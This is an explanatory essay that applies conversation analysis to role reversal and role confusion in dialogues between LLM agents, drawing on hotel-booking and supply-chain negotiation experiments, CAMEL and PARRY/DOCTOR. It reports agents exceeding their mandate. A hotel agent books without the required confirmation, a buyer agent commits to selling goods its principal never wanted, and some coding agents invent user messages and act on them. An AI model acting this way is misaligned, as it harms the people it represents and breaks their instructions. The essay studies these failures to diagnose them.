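# Role confusion and role reversal in dialogues between conversational agents

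## How turns and questions work, and how chat models label speakers

Conversational agents are programs that use large language models to converse in ordinary sentences. Role confusion is the general term for when such an agent loses track of which party to a conversation it is. Whoever deploys an agent assigns it a role, such as customer or doctor. When two agents talk to each other, one sometimes produces turns that belong to its partner's role, which is called role reversal. This matters in practice because firms are preparing to let their agents bargain with other firms' agents, and because developers test assistants against models that play the customer or the patient. Conversation analysis, a field of sociology that studies recordings of real talk, has exact terms for the conversational patterns that an agent breaks when it confuses roles.

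In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one agent book a hotel room for a human and another sell rooms for the hotel. In one conversation, the hotel agent (GPT-4o) offered Room 103 with late checkout at $160 a night and asked whether to go ahead. The customer agent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) replied, "Excellent! I've saved that offer for you." It listed what the hotel would get (a king-sized bed, Wi-Fi, a desk), asked "Is there anything else I can assist you with today", and gave the hotel the option of finalising the booking. The hotel agent confirmed the booking. In another conversation, the customer agent put together its own package and the hotel agent accepted it.

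The Room 103 deal was probably a bad one for the customer. In the customer prompt that Shekkizhar and colleagues print, the limit is $150 a night, and the customer gains a point for each dollar under it and loses a point for each dollar over. Late checkout is worth 3 points. The customer agent did not object to going from $140 to $160 to get late checkout. If that prompt applied here, the customer lost 20 points on the price and gained 3 for the late checkout.

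### Who speaks next

A turn is one party's stretch of talk before another party speaks. In ordinary conversation, nobody fixes in advance who will speak next, for how long or about what. Yet people overwhelmingly talk one at a time, overlaps are short, and the next speaker often starts with no gap. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, explained this with two components and a short set of rules.

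The first component is the unit that speakers build turns from. It can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word ("Huh?" will do). Listeners can tell roughly, while a unit is still under way, where it is going to end. The first point at which it could be complete is a transition-relevance place, meaning a point where the speaker may change, though the same speaker may also carry on. The second component is the set of ways in which the next turn finds an owner: either the current speaker picks someone, or someone picks themselves. At the first transition-relevance place of any turn, these rules apply in order:

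1. If the current speaker has picked someone, for example by asking them a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak next. Nobody else has either.
2. If the current speaker has picked nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue, but need not.

If the current speaker continues, the whole set of rules applies again at each transition-relevance place until someone else takes over. The order of the rules prevents two people from having a claim to the same turn, which could happen if the first two rules applied at once and the speaker picked one person while another started talking. The order also puts some pressure on speakers who want to choose who talks next, because they have to do so before the first possible end of their turn, when anyone may start talking.

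Most of this matters little when there are only two parties. They alternate, *a* then *b* then *a*, in turns of varying length. Schegloff, in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968), had already noticed that this formula does not settle which person is *a* and which is *b*. On the telephone, a separate rule settles it by having the person who picks up speak first. Schegloff found a single exception in roughly 500 calls involving a police department.

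To see what the rule was good for, Schegloff imagined someone breaking it, which led to a role reversal. A man picks up the ringing phone and says nothing. After a while, the caller tries "Hello?" The man treats this as the greeting of a person answering a phone, so he now has to give a caller's opening line. He can't, because he has no reason for calling and doesn't know whom he is talking to, so he cannot greet them by name or decide whether to introduce himself as Bill or as Mr Smith. Schegloff found it hard to keep track of who was who while inventing the scene.

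Lack of information is a weaker check on a language model. In one supply-chain conversation that Shekkizhar and colleagues collected, a purchasing agent was looking for lithium-ion cells, and the sales agent replied that its catalogue had no details on them. The purchasing agent had no cells to sell, but it then sent a formal proposal to sell 100,000 at US$3.20 each, with delivery in 25 days.

### What a question makes due

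Sacks and colleagues state that the turn-taking rules for conversation don't limit what a speaker does with a turn. They contrast this with interviews, where turns alternate between questions and answers. In conversation, the limits come mostly from the previous turn.

The basic case is the adjacency pair, which *Opening up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973) defines as two adjacent utterances by different speakers, with a first part followed by a second part. The parts match in type, so a question goes with an answer, a greeting with a greeting, and an offer with an acceptance or a refusal. Once a first part is recognisably complete, its speaker should stop, and the next speaker should produce a matching second part.

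What makes a turn an answer is the question it follows, not its grammar or meaning. A hotel guest can say "a king-sized bed" in answer to "What kind of bed would you like?", and the clerk can say the same words in answer to "What's in Room 103?" So nobody can judge whether a turn suits a role by looking at the turn alone. An answer also shows the person who asked whether the other party understood the question and is willing to go along with it, so the asker can step in if not.

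A missing answer means something, unlike nearly all the other things a person leaves unsaid. Schegloff, in *Notes on a Conversational Practice* (1972), used the term conditional relevance for the link between the parts of a pair, such as a question and its answer. Once the first part is given, the second is due, and if it does not come, it is "officially" absent. People respond to that absence by asking again, or by concluding that the other party doesn't know, is dodging the question or has something to hide.

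But an answer can be late without being absent. Schegloff invented this example of an insertion sequence, in which one question and its answer sit inside another pair:

| Speaker | Words | What the turn does |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Are you coming tonight?" | Opens the outer pair |
| B | "Can I bring a guest?" | Opens the inner pair |
| A | "Sure." | Closes the inner pair |
| B | "I'll be there." | Closes the outer pair |

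A can't fairly object that B's first turn doesn't answer the question, because B needs the inner answer in order to give the outer one. In principle the nesting could continue indefinitely. A could have asked "Male or female?" before saying yes, and B could have asked why it mattered. Real conversations rarely nest so deeply, but they can take a long time to return to the outer question. In *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of "Coherence" in Talk-in-Interaction* (1990), Schegloff analyzed a 1974 phone call in which a teenager named Bonnie asks her friend Jim to lend her his gun. Jim says yes about 80 transcript lines later. First he learns that a BB gun would do, that she would like a really long one, and that she needs it for a pantomime to a song from *Annie Get Your Gun* in drama class. Although the subject wanders, both of them treat the talk as leading up to a reply to her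 request.

This gives a way to separate two questions that a customer agent might ask when the hotel agent asks whether to go ahead with the booking. "Does that include breakfast?" is an insertion. The customer still has to answer yes or no, and the hotel's reply about breakfast will help it decide which. The customer might instead ask whether the hotel would like to finalise the booking, as the agent in the Room 103 conversation did. That question repeats the hotel's own first part, and no answer to it could help the customer decide.

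### One text with labels in it

A language model receives a dialogue as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with no separate input for turns or speakers. It computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how to get a dialogue from a language model. A program starts with a prompt that sets the scene like a play, with some sample lines that each begin with a character's name and a colon. It then interleaves the model's text with the user's, and removes these cues before the user sees the reply. The user sees two parties exchanging messages, while the model receives a single script that grows with every turn and ends with a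 cue for the part to continue. They also point out that the prompt's description of the character is necessarily brief, and that the conversation can later extend or overwrite it.

Their account dates from May 2023 and mostly concerns models before post-training, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a helpful assistant. Today's chat models work on the same principle with a stricter format. A developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role label. "System" marks the standing instructions, "user" the person the model is serving, "assistant" the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" the results from outside programs. A chat template, a fixed formatting rule for a given model, then joins the list into a single text, with special markers at the start and end of each message. The text ends with the marker that opens an assistant message. The model continues from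 there until it produces the closing marker, and the software then stops it.

Chat formats normally have no label for "customer" or "seller", so an agent's assigned role exists only as sentences in its system prompt. During post-training, the model has mostly seen conversations in which the party labeled "assistant" is the one who helps.

### Two models, two copies

Connecting two such models takes a program that passes messages between them. In the hotel experiment, each agent had a system prompt with its identity, objectives and private scoring rules. The hotel agent had tools to look up rooms and make a booking, and the customer agent had tools to evaluate and store offers. "I've saved that offer" may therefore have been true, and the mistake was in adding "for you". When a message arrived, the agent could call its tools and run the model up to ten times before replying. The program passed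 on only the reply, so neither agent could see the other's instructions, tool results or reasoning, and each kept its own version of the history. The conversation ended when the agents completed the task, when each had taken 12 turns, or when either agent used a tool for ending it.

Two histories mean two sets of labels. In the usual arrangement an agent's own words carry the label "assistant" in its copy, and its partner's words carry the label "user". Under that arrangement, these are the two copies of the Room 103 exchange once the hotel agent has confirmed, with each turn cut down to one sentence:

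| | In the customer agent's copy | In the hotel agent's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The customer's role, goals and scoring, as **system** | The hotel's role, goals and scoring, as **system** |
| Hotel agent's first turn | "Would you like to proceed with this booking?" as **user** | "Would you like to proceed with this booking?" as **assistant** |
| Customer agent's turn | "Is there anything else I can assist you with today" as **assistant** | "Is there anything else I can assist you with today" as **user** |
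| Hotel agent's second turn | "Your booking is confirmed!" as **user** | "Your booking is confirmed!" as **assistant** |

Every message has opposite labels in the two copies, and each agent is the assistant in its own. This fits the hotel agent fairly well, since selling rooms politely is close to what an assistant normally does. The customer agent is also labelled "assistant", but its assigned role is to be the one whom others assist, and the agent it is bargaining against has the "user" label, which normally belongs to the person an assistant serves. Its offer of help therefore fits its label but clashes with its role. The offer would also have been a good report to the human who wanted the room. Experiments are needed to determine whether the labels help to cause such turns. Not every program keeps a separate copy for each agent. The baseline condition in *SPASM* (2026), a method for simulating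 conversations between personas, concatenated the history instead, and role reversal was common under it.

### Whose turn, and what kind of turn

The program in the middle also decides who speaks. Nonomura and Mori (2024) observe in *Who Speaks Next?* that in most chat systems the model's turn begins when a message arrives, and the model cannot stay silent or speak up unprompted. Spoken dialogue systems have a harder task because they need to find the transition-relevance places in a stream of speech. In *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024) had 118 listeners mark such places in 55 recorded turns by saying things like "hmm" wherever a response seemed to fit. The language models of the time had trouble predicting them.

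A group chat with three or more agents needs a way to choose the next speaker. Nonomura and Mori built the 1974 turn-taking rules into agents that play a murder-mystery game. If a turn contains a first part, such as a question, addressed to a particular agent, that agent speaks next. Otherwise each agent rates the importance of its possible contribution from 0 to 9, and the one with the highest rating speaks. Conversations broke down significantly less often with this mechanism.

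When people talk, a question both picks the next speaker and limits what that speaker can properly do. In a two-agent chat, the software picks the next speaker, so an agent cannot get that wrong. But the model alone must work out how to respond properly, using its copy of the text to tell which first parts (such as questions) are still open, which party owes the reply, and which party it is.

The agents in the Room 103 conversation alternated turns perfectly. The hotel agent made an offer, which the customer agent should then have accepted or refused. Apart from an "Excellent!" that could pass for a yes, the customer agent did neither and asked the hotel's question instead. The hotel agent had instructions to book only after confirmation, but it booked the room without asking again.

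## Unequal roles: who may ask and who must answer

Two friends on the phone can each ask questions, tell stories, complain or change the subject. A witness in court can do little besides answer the lawyer's questions, and the judge will probably intervene if the witness starts questioning the lawyer. We need to know which turns belong to which role before we can say that an agent has produced a turn belonging to its partner's role, and institutions differ a lot in how firmly they assign turns to roles.

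### Turns handed out in advance

Conversation analysts classify courtroom talk as institutional talk. Paul Drew and John Heritage gave the general account of it in *Talk at Work* (1992), a collection of studies of courtrooms, clinics, news interviews and emergency calls. Heritage and Clayman, in *Talk in Action* (2010), pick out three features from that account. Participants pursue a limited set of institutional goals, they often face restrictions on what each of them may contribute, and they interpret what they hear in light of the activity. For example, "How have you been?" might get "Fine" from a friend and a list of symptoms from a patient. Heritage and Clayman don't think anyone can draw a sharp line between institutional talk and ordinary conversation, since a witness must follow legal rules but still uses everyday conversational skills to build each answer.

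Atkinson and Drew (1979), in *Order in Court*, compared the examination of witnesses with conversation. A court, unlike a conversation, fixes in advance who speaks when and what kind of turn each speaker takes, so the lawyer asks and the witness answers. This solves the practical problem of getting nearly everyone in a full courtroom to keep quiet and follow. Within this format, lawyers can still build up to an accusation over several questions, and witnesses can anticipate it and defend themselves early. A guard who is asked whether he heard the alarm might say that he did but that his radio was broken, because he expects the next question to be why he called nobody.

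News interviews similarly have roles that are fixed before anyone speaks. The interviewer asks questions and the interviewee answers them. Greatbatch (1988), in *A turn-taking system for British news interviews*, called this turn-type preallocation and traced many of the differences between news interviews and everyday conversation to it. *Journalistic Questioning* (2019) points out that asking is an obligation for the journalist as well as a choice. In conversation, people constantly say "oh" when they get an answer, but Heritage and Clayman note that this is almost unknown in many institutional settings. The likely reason in news interviews is that the answer is meant to inform the audience, not the interviewer.

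An agent's assigned role resembles these arrangements because a developer writes it before the conversation begins. However, a judge can stop a witness who asks questions, while the program connecting two agents usually enforces only the order of turns.

### Who asks the questions in a clinic

Doctors ask patients far more questions than patients ask them, although no rule stops patients from asking. *Asking questions about medication* (Sleath, Roter and colleagues, 1999) analyzed recordings of 467 outpatient visits. Doctors asked an average of 9.3 questions about medication per visit, according to a summary of the study, *Doctors and patients need to ask each other more questions about medications*. Just over half of the patients who took any medication asked about it, and those who asked averaged 2.4 questions. Patients therefore asked roughly one in nine of the medication questions.

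Patients look much more inquisitive when the measure is the share of them who ask at least one question. In *Patients' question-asking behavior during primary care visits*, 92% of 834 patients in 20 practices did. The study tested a programme that encourages patients to ask questions, but the rate was about the same in the control group. The 92% figure is compatible with the previous result, because a patient who asks one question while the doctor asks thirty still counts as having asked.

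The imbalance can keep the person who answers from raising important concerns. *Problems and Prospects in the Study of Physician-Patient Interaction* (Heritage and Maynard, 2006) describes an early study of 800 visits to a children's hospital in Los Angeles. A quarter of the parents said they had not mentioned their greatest concern, because they had no opportunity or encouragement to do so.

Ten Have (1991), in *Talk and institution*, argued that doctors and patients produce the asymmetry in who asks questions turn by turn, and that it is not simply there from the start. This challenges the explanation that the institution gives doctors the right to ask, much as a court gives it to lawyers.

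A consultation in Heritage and Clayman's book illustrates these unequal roles. A doctor asks a woman who runs a restaurant, "Alcohol use?" She says "moderate". He asks her to define that, and she replies that she doesn't get out of the restaurant very much, which implies she drinks only in company. He asks whether she drinks daily. She says "Pardon?", though she plainly heard him, and he asks again. After a long pause, she says she usually goes out about once a week, and he accepts this.

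The doctor wanted a frequency, and the patient wanted him to know that she doesn't drink alone. He got something close to a number because he kept asking and she kept answering, but she also used her answers to tell him about her social life. If he had accepted "moderate", or if she had asked why he needed to know, the conversation would have been more equal. The extract also shows that question counts can be hard to interpret. The patient's only question is "Pardon?", while the doctor asks five, including an earlier one about smoking.

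Maynard (1991), in *Interaction and asymmetry in clinical discourse*, also disputed explanations that attribute clinicians' dominance to their authority. In a review of *Talk at Work*, Goodwin (1996) describes Maynard's recordings of clinicians telling families that a child has an intellectual disability. The clinicians first asked the families how they saw the child, then worked their assessments into the diagnosis, so that both sides contributed to it. *Talk at Work* also contains Schegloff's study of a television encounter between the news anchor Dan Rather and George Bush, in which the two men produced and challenged the interview format moment by moment.

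One party's turn can also push the other party into a new role. Gail Jefferson and John Lee, whose chapter Goodwin also describes, studied people who received advice while telling someone about their troubles. The advice moved the occasion towards a service encounter, in which the person with the problem became something like a client. Jefferson and Lee focused on cases where the tellers rejected the advice. The customer agent in the Room 103 conversation made a similar move when it asked whether it could assist with anything else, which left the hotel agent only the role of customer.

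The institution still matters despite ten Have's objection. The doctor had a medical reason for wanting a frequency, and the patient had come for a doctor's judgment. But if people have to keep up even well-established roles turn by turn, the line "you are the patient" in a system prompt isn't enough to maintain the role. The agent has to act as the patient in every turn, and its partner has to keep treating it as one.

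### Statements that work as questions

Counting questions is harder still because many of them don't look like questions. Heritage (2012) argued in *Epistemics in action* that whether a turn gives information or asks for it depends on who the parties think knows more about the matter, and that this can override the grammar. Suppose a hotel clerk tells a guest, "Your flight gets in at nine." The guest knows more about the flight than the clerk does, so the guest should confirm or correct the statement. If an airline employee says the same thing, it gives the guest information. A turn phrased as a question can also give information, as in "Did you know the pool is closed?"

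Patients have primary knowledge of their own bodies, as the University of Helsinki's *Asymmetric communication encounters* notes, so medical visits include many statements that work as questions. If a doctor says "You've been sleeping badly," the patient will normally answer.

*Epistemic status and the recognizability of social actions* (2016) raises a good objection to this account. Heritage argues that people use relative knowledge to recognise what a turn is doing, but it isn't clear how they recognise who knows more in a particular case. If two old friends disagree about which of them remembers a holiday better, it may also be unclear whether the one who says "We stayed by the harbour" is asking or telling the other.

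Some role reversals are easier to identify when agents have private instructions. In the hotel experiment, only the customer agent knew the client's price limit. If the hotel agent writes "So you'd like to stay under $150", that works as a question, which the customer agent can confirm, deny or dodge. If the customer agent writes the same sentence to the hotel agent, it attributes the budget to the hotel, which is selling the room. The wording is the same in both cases, so someone looking for a role reversal has to know whose budget it is.

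### Whose position the words state

An agent that bargains for a client speaks for somebody else. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Forms of Talk* (1981), split the speaker into an animator, who voices the words, an author, who composes them, and a principal, whose position the words express. One person usually fills all three roles. But when a press secretary reads a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a president, the secretary is the animator, the speechwriter the author and the president the principal.

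News interviewers depend on this split. When an interviewer says "Your critics call this plan reckless", the critics are the principals of the charge. Goodwin describes how Steven Clayman extended Goffman's ideas to show how interviewers disagree with people or undermine their credibility while keeping the neutral stance their job requires.

A speaker can also manoeuvre someone else into being the author of a statement. In another chapter that Goodwin reviews, Jörg Bergmann studied psychiatrists who described patients' odd behaviour by saying what it was not, for example that someone had run across the street "not so completely dressed". The patient then had to supply the word "naked", and so became the author of the incriminating statement.

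In the hotel experiment, the customer agent composes and voices its turns, so it is their author and animator, but the principal is the human who wants the room. If the agent agrees to $160, the human pays it. When the agent asks the hotel "Is there anything else I can assist you with today", it is still the author and animator, but the human is no longer the principal, because a person who wants a room does not want to offer the hotel customer service. The question expresses the hotel's position, if anyone's. It may be a stock line that the model learned as an assistant, in which case it has no principal in the conversation.

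The split helps separate role reversal from turns that merely contain the other side's words. A customer agent that writes "You're offering Room 103 with late checkout for $160" is repeating the hotel's terms, and the hotel is still the principal for those terms. A buyer can also draft a clause that commits the seller and ask the seller to sign it. The buyer is the author of that clause, but it doesn't state the seller's position until the seller adopts it. The purchasing agent that offered to sell lithium-ion cells, by contrast, made a commitment that its principal never wanted.

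### Three pairs of roles

The rights and duties of doctor and patient are the most studied. The sociologist Talcott Parsons described them in 1951, and Heritage and Maynard summarise his account. The doctor applies general technical standards, keeps to medical matters, avoids deep emotional involvement and puts the patient's welfare first. Illness exempts patients from their normal duties and from blame for being ill. In return, they must want to get well, seek competent help and follow the treatment. Parsons recognised that real visits only approximate this.

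Buyers and sellers have a different arrangement, and users and assistants have another. The table compares the usual arrangements, leaving aside special cases such as a seller with a legal duty to advise the buyer.

| | Doctor and patient | Buyer and seller | User and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually asks more | The doctor | Either | The user |
| What each knows best | The doctor knows medicine; the patient knows the symptoms | The seller knows the stock and its lowest price; the buyer knows the need and the limit | The user knows what they want; the assistant may know more about the subject |
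| Whose interests come first | The patient's, for both | Each party's own | The user's, within limits that the developer sets |
| What each owes the other | The doctor owes a diagnosis and advice; the patient owes honest answers | The seller owes a true description; the buyer owes payment if they agree | The assistant owes help or a refusal; the user owes a clear enough request |
| Who can say yes | The patient, to treatment | Each, to the other's offer | The user, to what the assistant proposes |

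The helper asks most of the questions in a clinic but answers most of them in a chat with an assistant. An agent playing a doctor therefore helps somebody, as a chat model normally does, but has to ask many more questions. An agent playing a patient has to seek help but spends most of the visit answering. Both roles partly match a chat model's usual one, which may be related to the low rates of role reversal in medical consultations between agents. A buyer's agent has a harder combination because the seller is polite and helpful but wants a higher price.

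The table also shows why counting questions cannot identify a role. A hotel clerk may ask for the dates, the number of guests, the type of bed and the budget before the customer has asked anything. A cautious customer may then ask about breakfast, parking, noise and refunds. Either party could ask more questions than the other without leaving its role.

Even in medicine, the balance of control varies. Heritage and Maynard report a large study by Debra Roter and colleagues of routine visits for chronic illness, in which doctors largely drove 66% of the visits. About 20% were close to a mutual model, in which both parties contributed. Another 8% were mostly "consumerist", where the patient sets the goals and makes the decisions while the doctor acts as a technical consultant. Patients in such visits keep the role of patient even if they run the whole conversation.

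The purpose of a speaker's questions reveals more about its role than their number does. The clerk asks about dates to find a room the hotel can sell, while the customer asks about breakfast to decide whether to buy. "Would you like to proceed with this booking?" makes sense only from the clerk, because the clerk makes bookings and the customer decides whether to have one. Offers and acceptances reveal more than questions because they commit someone to something. Even offers have to be read in context, since a customer can properly offer $140 for the room but reverses roles if it offers the room itself.

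### PARRY and DOCTOR

On 18 September 1972, two programs kept to unequal roles for a whole conversation. PARRY, running at Stanford's AI laboratory, simulated a patient with paranoia, and DOCTOR, running at the company BBN in Massachusetts, imitated a psychotherapist. They were connected through UCLA. DOCTOR was a version of ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum had described in 1966. Vint Cerf published the transcript as *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (1973), with some jokes of his own in the margins. ELIZAGen's *PARRY Parries Again* suggests that a fairly close replication should be possible, because a version of the BBN program still runs.

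DOCTOR opened by asking PARRY to describe its problems, and PARRY replied that people got on its nerves sometimes. That is an orderly adjacency pair, with a request as the first part and a description as the second. Things were less orderly by the time PARRY got on to organised crime:

| Speaker | Words | What the turn does |
|---|---|---|
| PARRY | "What do you know about racketeers?" | First part, a question |
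| DOCTOR | "Why do you ask?" | First part, a question. PARRY's question has no answer yet |
| PARRY | "What experience have you had gambling?" | First part, a question. DOCTOR's question has no answer either |
| DOCTOR | "Why does that question interest you?" | First part, a question about PARRY's question |
| PARRY | "I like horseraces." | Second part, a passable answer |
| DOCTOR | "What else do you like?" | First part, a question |
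| PARRY | "I know the mob controls the big rackets." | No clear second part. PARRY has gone back to its own subject |

"Why do you ask?" could have opened an insertion sequence, since a human therapist might want to know a patient's reason for asking before answering. But DOCTOR never returned to the subject of the racketeers. PARRY asked 12 questions over the session, and DOCTOR answered none of them. It replied to nine with another question and to the other three with lines such as "Please go on."

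DOCTOR asked about 44 questions, so counting questions would correctly identify it as the therapist here, but for a poor reason, since DOCTOR had little else to say. PARRY asked 12 questions without being a therapist, and several of them were a suspicious patient's challenges, such as "Why do you need to know that?" Searching for helpful phrases would work no better, because PARRY also said "I will help you if I trust you." An assistant could say that too, but in this conversation it is a wary patient's condition for cooperating.

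Hand-written rules produced these turns. DOCTOR often copied part of PARRY's sentence, swapped "I" and "you", and put the result into a ready-made frame. "You're entitled to your own opinion" became "What makes you think I am entitled to my own opinion?" The swap didn't always work. PARRY's complaint "You should pay more attention" became "Suppose you should pay more attention", which turned a remark about DOCTOR into one about PARRY. DOCTOR still sounded like a therapist, because the frames were all therapist's lines. Even when it mixed up pronouns, it could not start describing troubles of its own, as PARRY did about the racetrack.

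PARRY was equally limited and said "I went to the races" six times. Neither program could use the other's lines by mistake, because it didn't have them, whereas a language model can write both parts. This kept their roles stable, but the conversation made no progress. PARRY complained that it was tired of answering the same questions, and DOCTOR asked, "What resemblance do you see?" When PARRY said goodbye, DOCTOR stayed in its role and charged $399.29.

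## Kinds of role failure and how to tell them apart

PARRY and DOCTOR repeated themselves and left questions unanswered, but neither took over the other's role. Two language models can fail in those ways and also swap roles, sometimes within one conversation, so counting role reversals requires a way to tell them apart from the other failures.

### CAMEL's four failures

Li, Hammoud and colleagues, in *CAMEL* (2023), had pairs of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents work through tasks without human help. One agent, the "user", gave instructions and the other, the "assistant", carried them out. Each also had an occupation, so a stock trader might instruct a Python programmer to build a trading bot. Li and colleagues combined 50 occupations for each side with ten tasks per pair, which gave 25,000 conversations, and they reported four recurring problems:

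- In role flipping, the user and assistant switch roles, usually because the assistant starts giving instructions. In some cases the assistant suddenly took control and the user obeyed.
- In repeated instructions, the assistant hands the user's instruction back without carrying it out. The roles stay as they were.
- In flake replies, the assistant promises to act ("I will...") and then doesn't.
- In endless loops, the agents keep thanking each other or saying goodbye. According to Li and colleagues, some pairs recognised that they were stuck but could not stop.

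*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis et al., 2024) includes a conversation from the CAMEL data in which the user changed roles instead. The user is an accountant and the assistant is an actor who helps with the bookkeeping. At first, the accountant asks for three months of bank statements and the actor promises to retrieve them. By the ninth message, the accountant is writing solutions, starting with "I will enter all the expenses", and the actor answers, "Next request, please."

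Only the accountant has clearly changed roles. Li and colleagues told every assistant to end its solutions with "Next request", so the actor may be producing its usual closing line. The accountant's turn also looks like a flake reply, since it promises work instead of doing any. One turn can have two faults, and the taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because the causes interact.

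Das and colleagues treat digression as a separate fault. In their example, characters are solving a logic puzzle about four houses. The florist reminds everyone that each resident has different flowers, and the musician adds that each plays a different instrument. Both are in character but contribute nothing new.

### Three kinds of role confusion

Shekkizhar and colleagues call role reversal between agents "echoing". Let $I_i$ be an agent's assigned identity and $I_j$ its partner's. The agent is echoing at turn $t$ if the language or decisions in its message $m_t$ align with $I_j$ rather than $I_i$. An echoing agent need not repeat anything its partner said. For example, the purchasing agent that offered to sell lithium-ion cells was echoing, although the sales agent had made no such offer.

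An agent can also leave its role without taking its partner's. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built a taxonomy of failures from more than 200 tasks on seven multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) includes a checklist based on that taxonomy. The checklist describes disobeying a role as acting outside one's responsibilities, such as an analyst behaving like a coder. This is a role reversal only if the analyst is talking to a coder. Repeating finished steps and failing to notice that a task is over are separate entries.

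Speaker misattribution means treating words as having come from a party who did not say them. Shekkizhar and colleagues quote the reasoning of a customer agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) that was about to ask a hotel about rooms. The agent noted that "the user's instructions definitely want Wi-Fi" and planned to provide the details "back to the user". The Wi-Fi requirement came from its system prompt, but the message was going to the hotel, so the agent seems to have used "the user" to mean both its client and the hotel. Coding agents sometimes go further, inventing a message from the user and acting on it. Misattribution may lead to role reversal, but a customer agent can be wrong about who said something and still bargain like a customer.

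Persona drift is the gradual loss of assigned traits or style. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses a broader definition, the "progressive divergence of a model's behavior from its assigned role", which would include a slow role reversal. The narrower definition is more useful here because the two can occur separately. *SPASM* measures drift by asking an agent three questions during a conversation: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. An embedding model $E$ turns each answer into a vector, and the drift at turn $t$ is

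$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

where $A^{(0)}$ is the answer before the conversation and $A^{(t)}$ the answer at turn $t$. Identical answers score zero. None of the questions asks which party the agent is, so a client that had started advising its adviser could still score close to zero. *SPASM* uses a separate judge model to look for role reversals.

Studies of drift also differ in where the agent starts. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), drift means moving away from a model's default assistant persona, which happened most in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long coding sessions, mainly in how models described themselves and in their register, such as their formality. A model can change in both respects without acting as the developer it is working for. In *Investigating Assistant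 Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), models that simulate users drift in the opposite direction, towards the assistant, and write long, polite turns full of explanation. A simulated hotel guest that writes this way has lost some of a guest's style, but it reverses roles only when it starts offering the hotel help.

### A test in four steps

To classify a suspicious turn, take these questions in order:

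1. What kind of turn was due? Look for questions, requests and offers that still lack a reply. If there are none, work out what the activity needs next.
2. Who owed that turn, given the assigned roles?
3. Whose interests and knowledge does the turn express? Ask who would want to say it, who could know it and who could deliver what it promises. If these point in different directions, give most weight to who could deliver.
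4. Does the agent return to its assigned role afterwards?

The question about interests and knowledge determines whether the agent reversed roles. The questions about what was due help to identify the turn where the failure happened and to distinguish role reversal from other failures. The question about returning shows how long the reversal lasted.

Suppose a hotel agent says, "Room 12 is $140 a night. Shall I book it?" The customer agent has a limit of $150 and instructions to play a blunt traveller in a hurry. It should answer yes or no, or ask a question that would help it decide. The table applies the test to seven invented replies.

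| Invented reply from the customer agent | What the test finds | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | The customer gives the answer it owes | No failure |
| "So, Room 12 at $140, and you want to know whether to book." | The customer restates the hotel's question and doesn't answer | Repetition |
| "I will look into this right away." | The customer speaks for itself but gives no answer | Flake reply, unless an answer follows |
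| "You told me my limit is $150, so yes." | The customer answers, but the limit came from its instructions and not from the hotel | Speaker misattribution |
| "How delightful! I should be most grateful if you would." | The customer answers, but not like a blunt traveller | Persona drift, if it continues |
| "I can hold it for you until six. Shall I book it?" | The customer offers something that only the hotel can provide | Role reversal |
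| "Thanks again, and goodbye again!" (after the booking and two earlier rounds of goodbyes) | Nothing was due from anyone | Endless loop |

Repetition and role reversal are sometimes hard to separate. If the customer agent wrote only "Shall I book it?", it could be copying the hotel's words or offering to make the booking, and a reader might need the next few turns to tell which. In their judge prompt for hotel bookings, Shekkizhar and colleagues tell the judge to pay special attention to agents that repeat their partner's exact language. This should catch many reversals, but it could also flag a careful customer who repeats the terms to check them.

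It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has returned to its role. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5. When its user greeted it one day, it referred to Paul as someone else and said it couldn't send messages on Discord. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent went back to talking normally. Its software had been leaving Paul's description out of the system prompt on every turn after the first in a session.

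Fraile Navarro recreated the fault and the correction. When 18 agents that seemed to have recovered were asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one spoke as Paul. The rest spoke as Claude, the underlying model. All 17 agents that had kept Paul's description throughout spoke as Paul. Fraile Navarro revised the coding after seeing the answers, because "I'm Claude" is true and some answers named both Paul and the model. The original coding gave a similar result, counting 0 of the 18 and 15 of the 17 as speaking as Paul.

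Paul never took the user's role, so this was a return to the model's default identity, not a role reversal. But a customer agent could seem to recover from a reversal in the same way. If it has been selling rooms for three turns and then says "Thank you, that's perfect", it may have returned to the customer role, or it may just be polite. A question about whether the room suits its client would be better evidence that it had returned to its role.

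### Hard cases

The exchanges in this part that begin with "suppose" are invented. The others come from Shekkizhar and colleagues.

Suppose a shop owner's agent tells a programmer agent, "Write a script that emails customers about late orders," and the programmer asks, "How many days late?" This question is an insertion, and the programmer still has to write the script. It keeps its role if it eventually does.

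Li and colleagues were stricter. They advised that the assistant should not ask questions, because questions can contribute to role flipping, and they ended a conversation as a role reversal if the assistant gave the user an instruction. "Send me the order list" would presumably have counted, even though a programmer might need the list. The strict rule suited their purpose, which was to collect tidy pairs of instructions and solutions for other models to learn from, but it is too broad as a general definition of role reversal. "Now phone the three angriest customers and report back" would be a better candidate, because the programmer is setting the owner's tasks.

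A counter-offer can sound like something the other side would say. Suppose a hotel agent asks for $140 and the customer agent replies, "I can do $120 if you include parking." A seller could also say "I can do $120," but here the customer would still pay and the hotel would still provide the parking, so the customer has kept its role.

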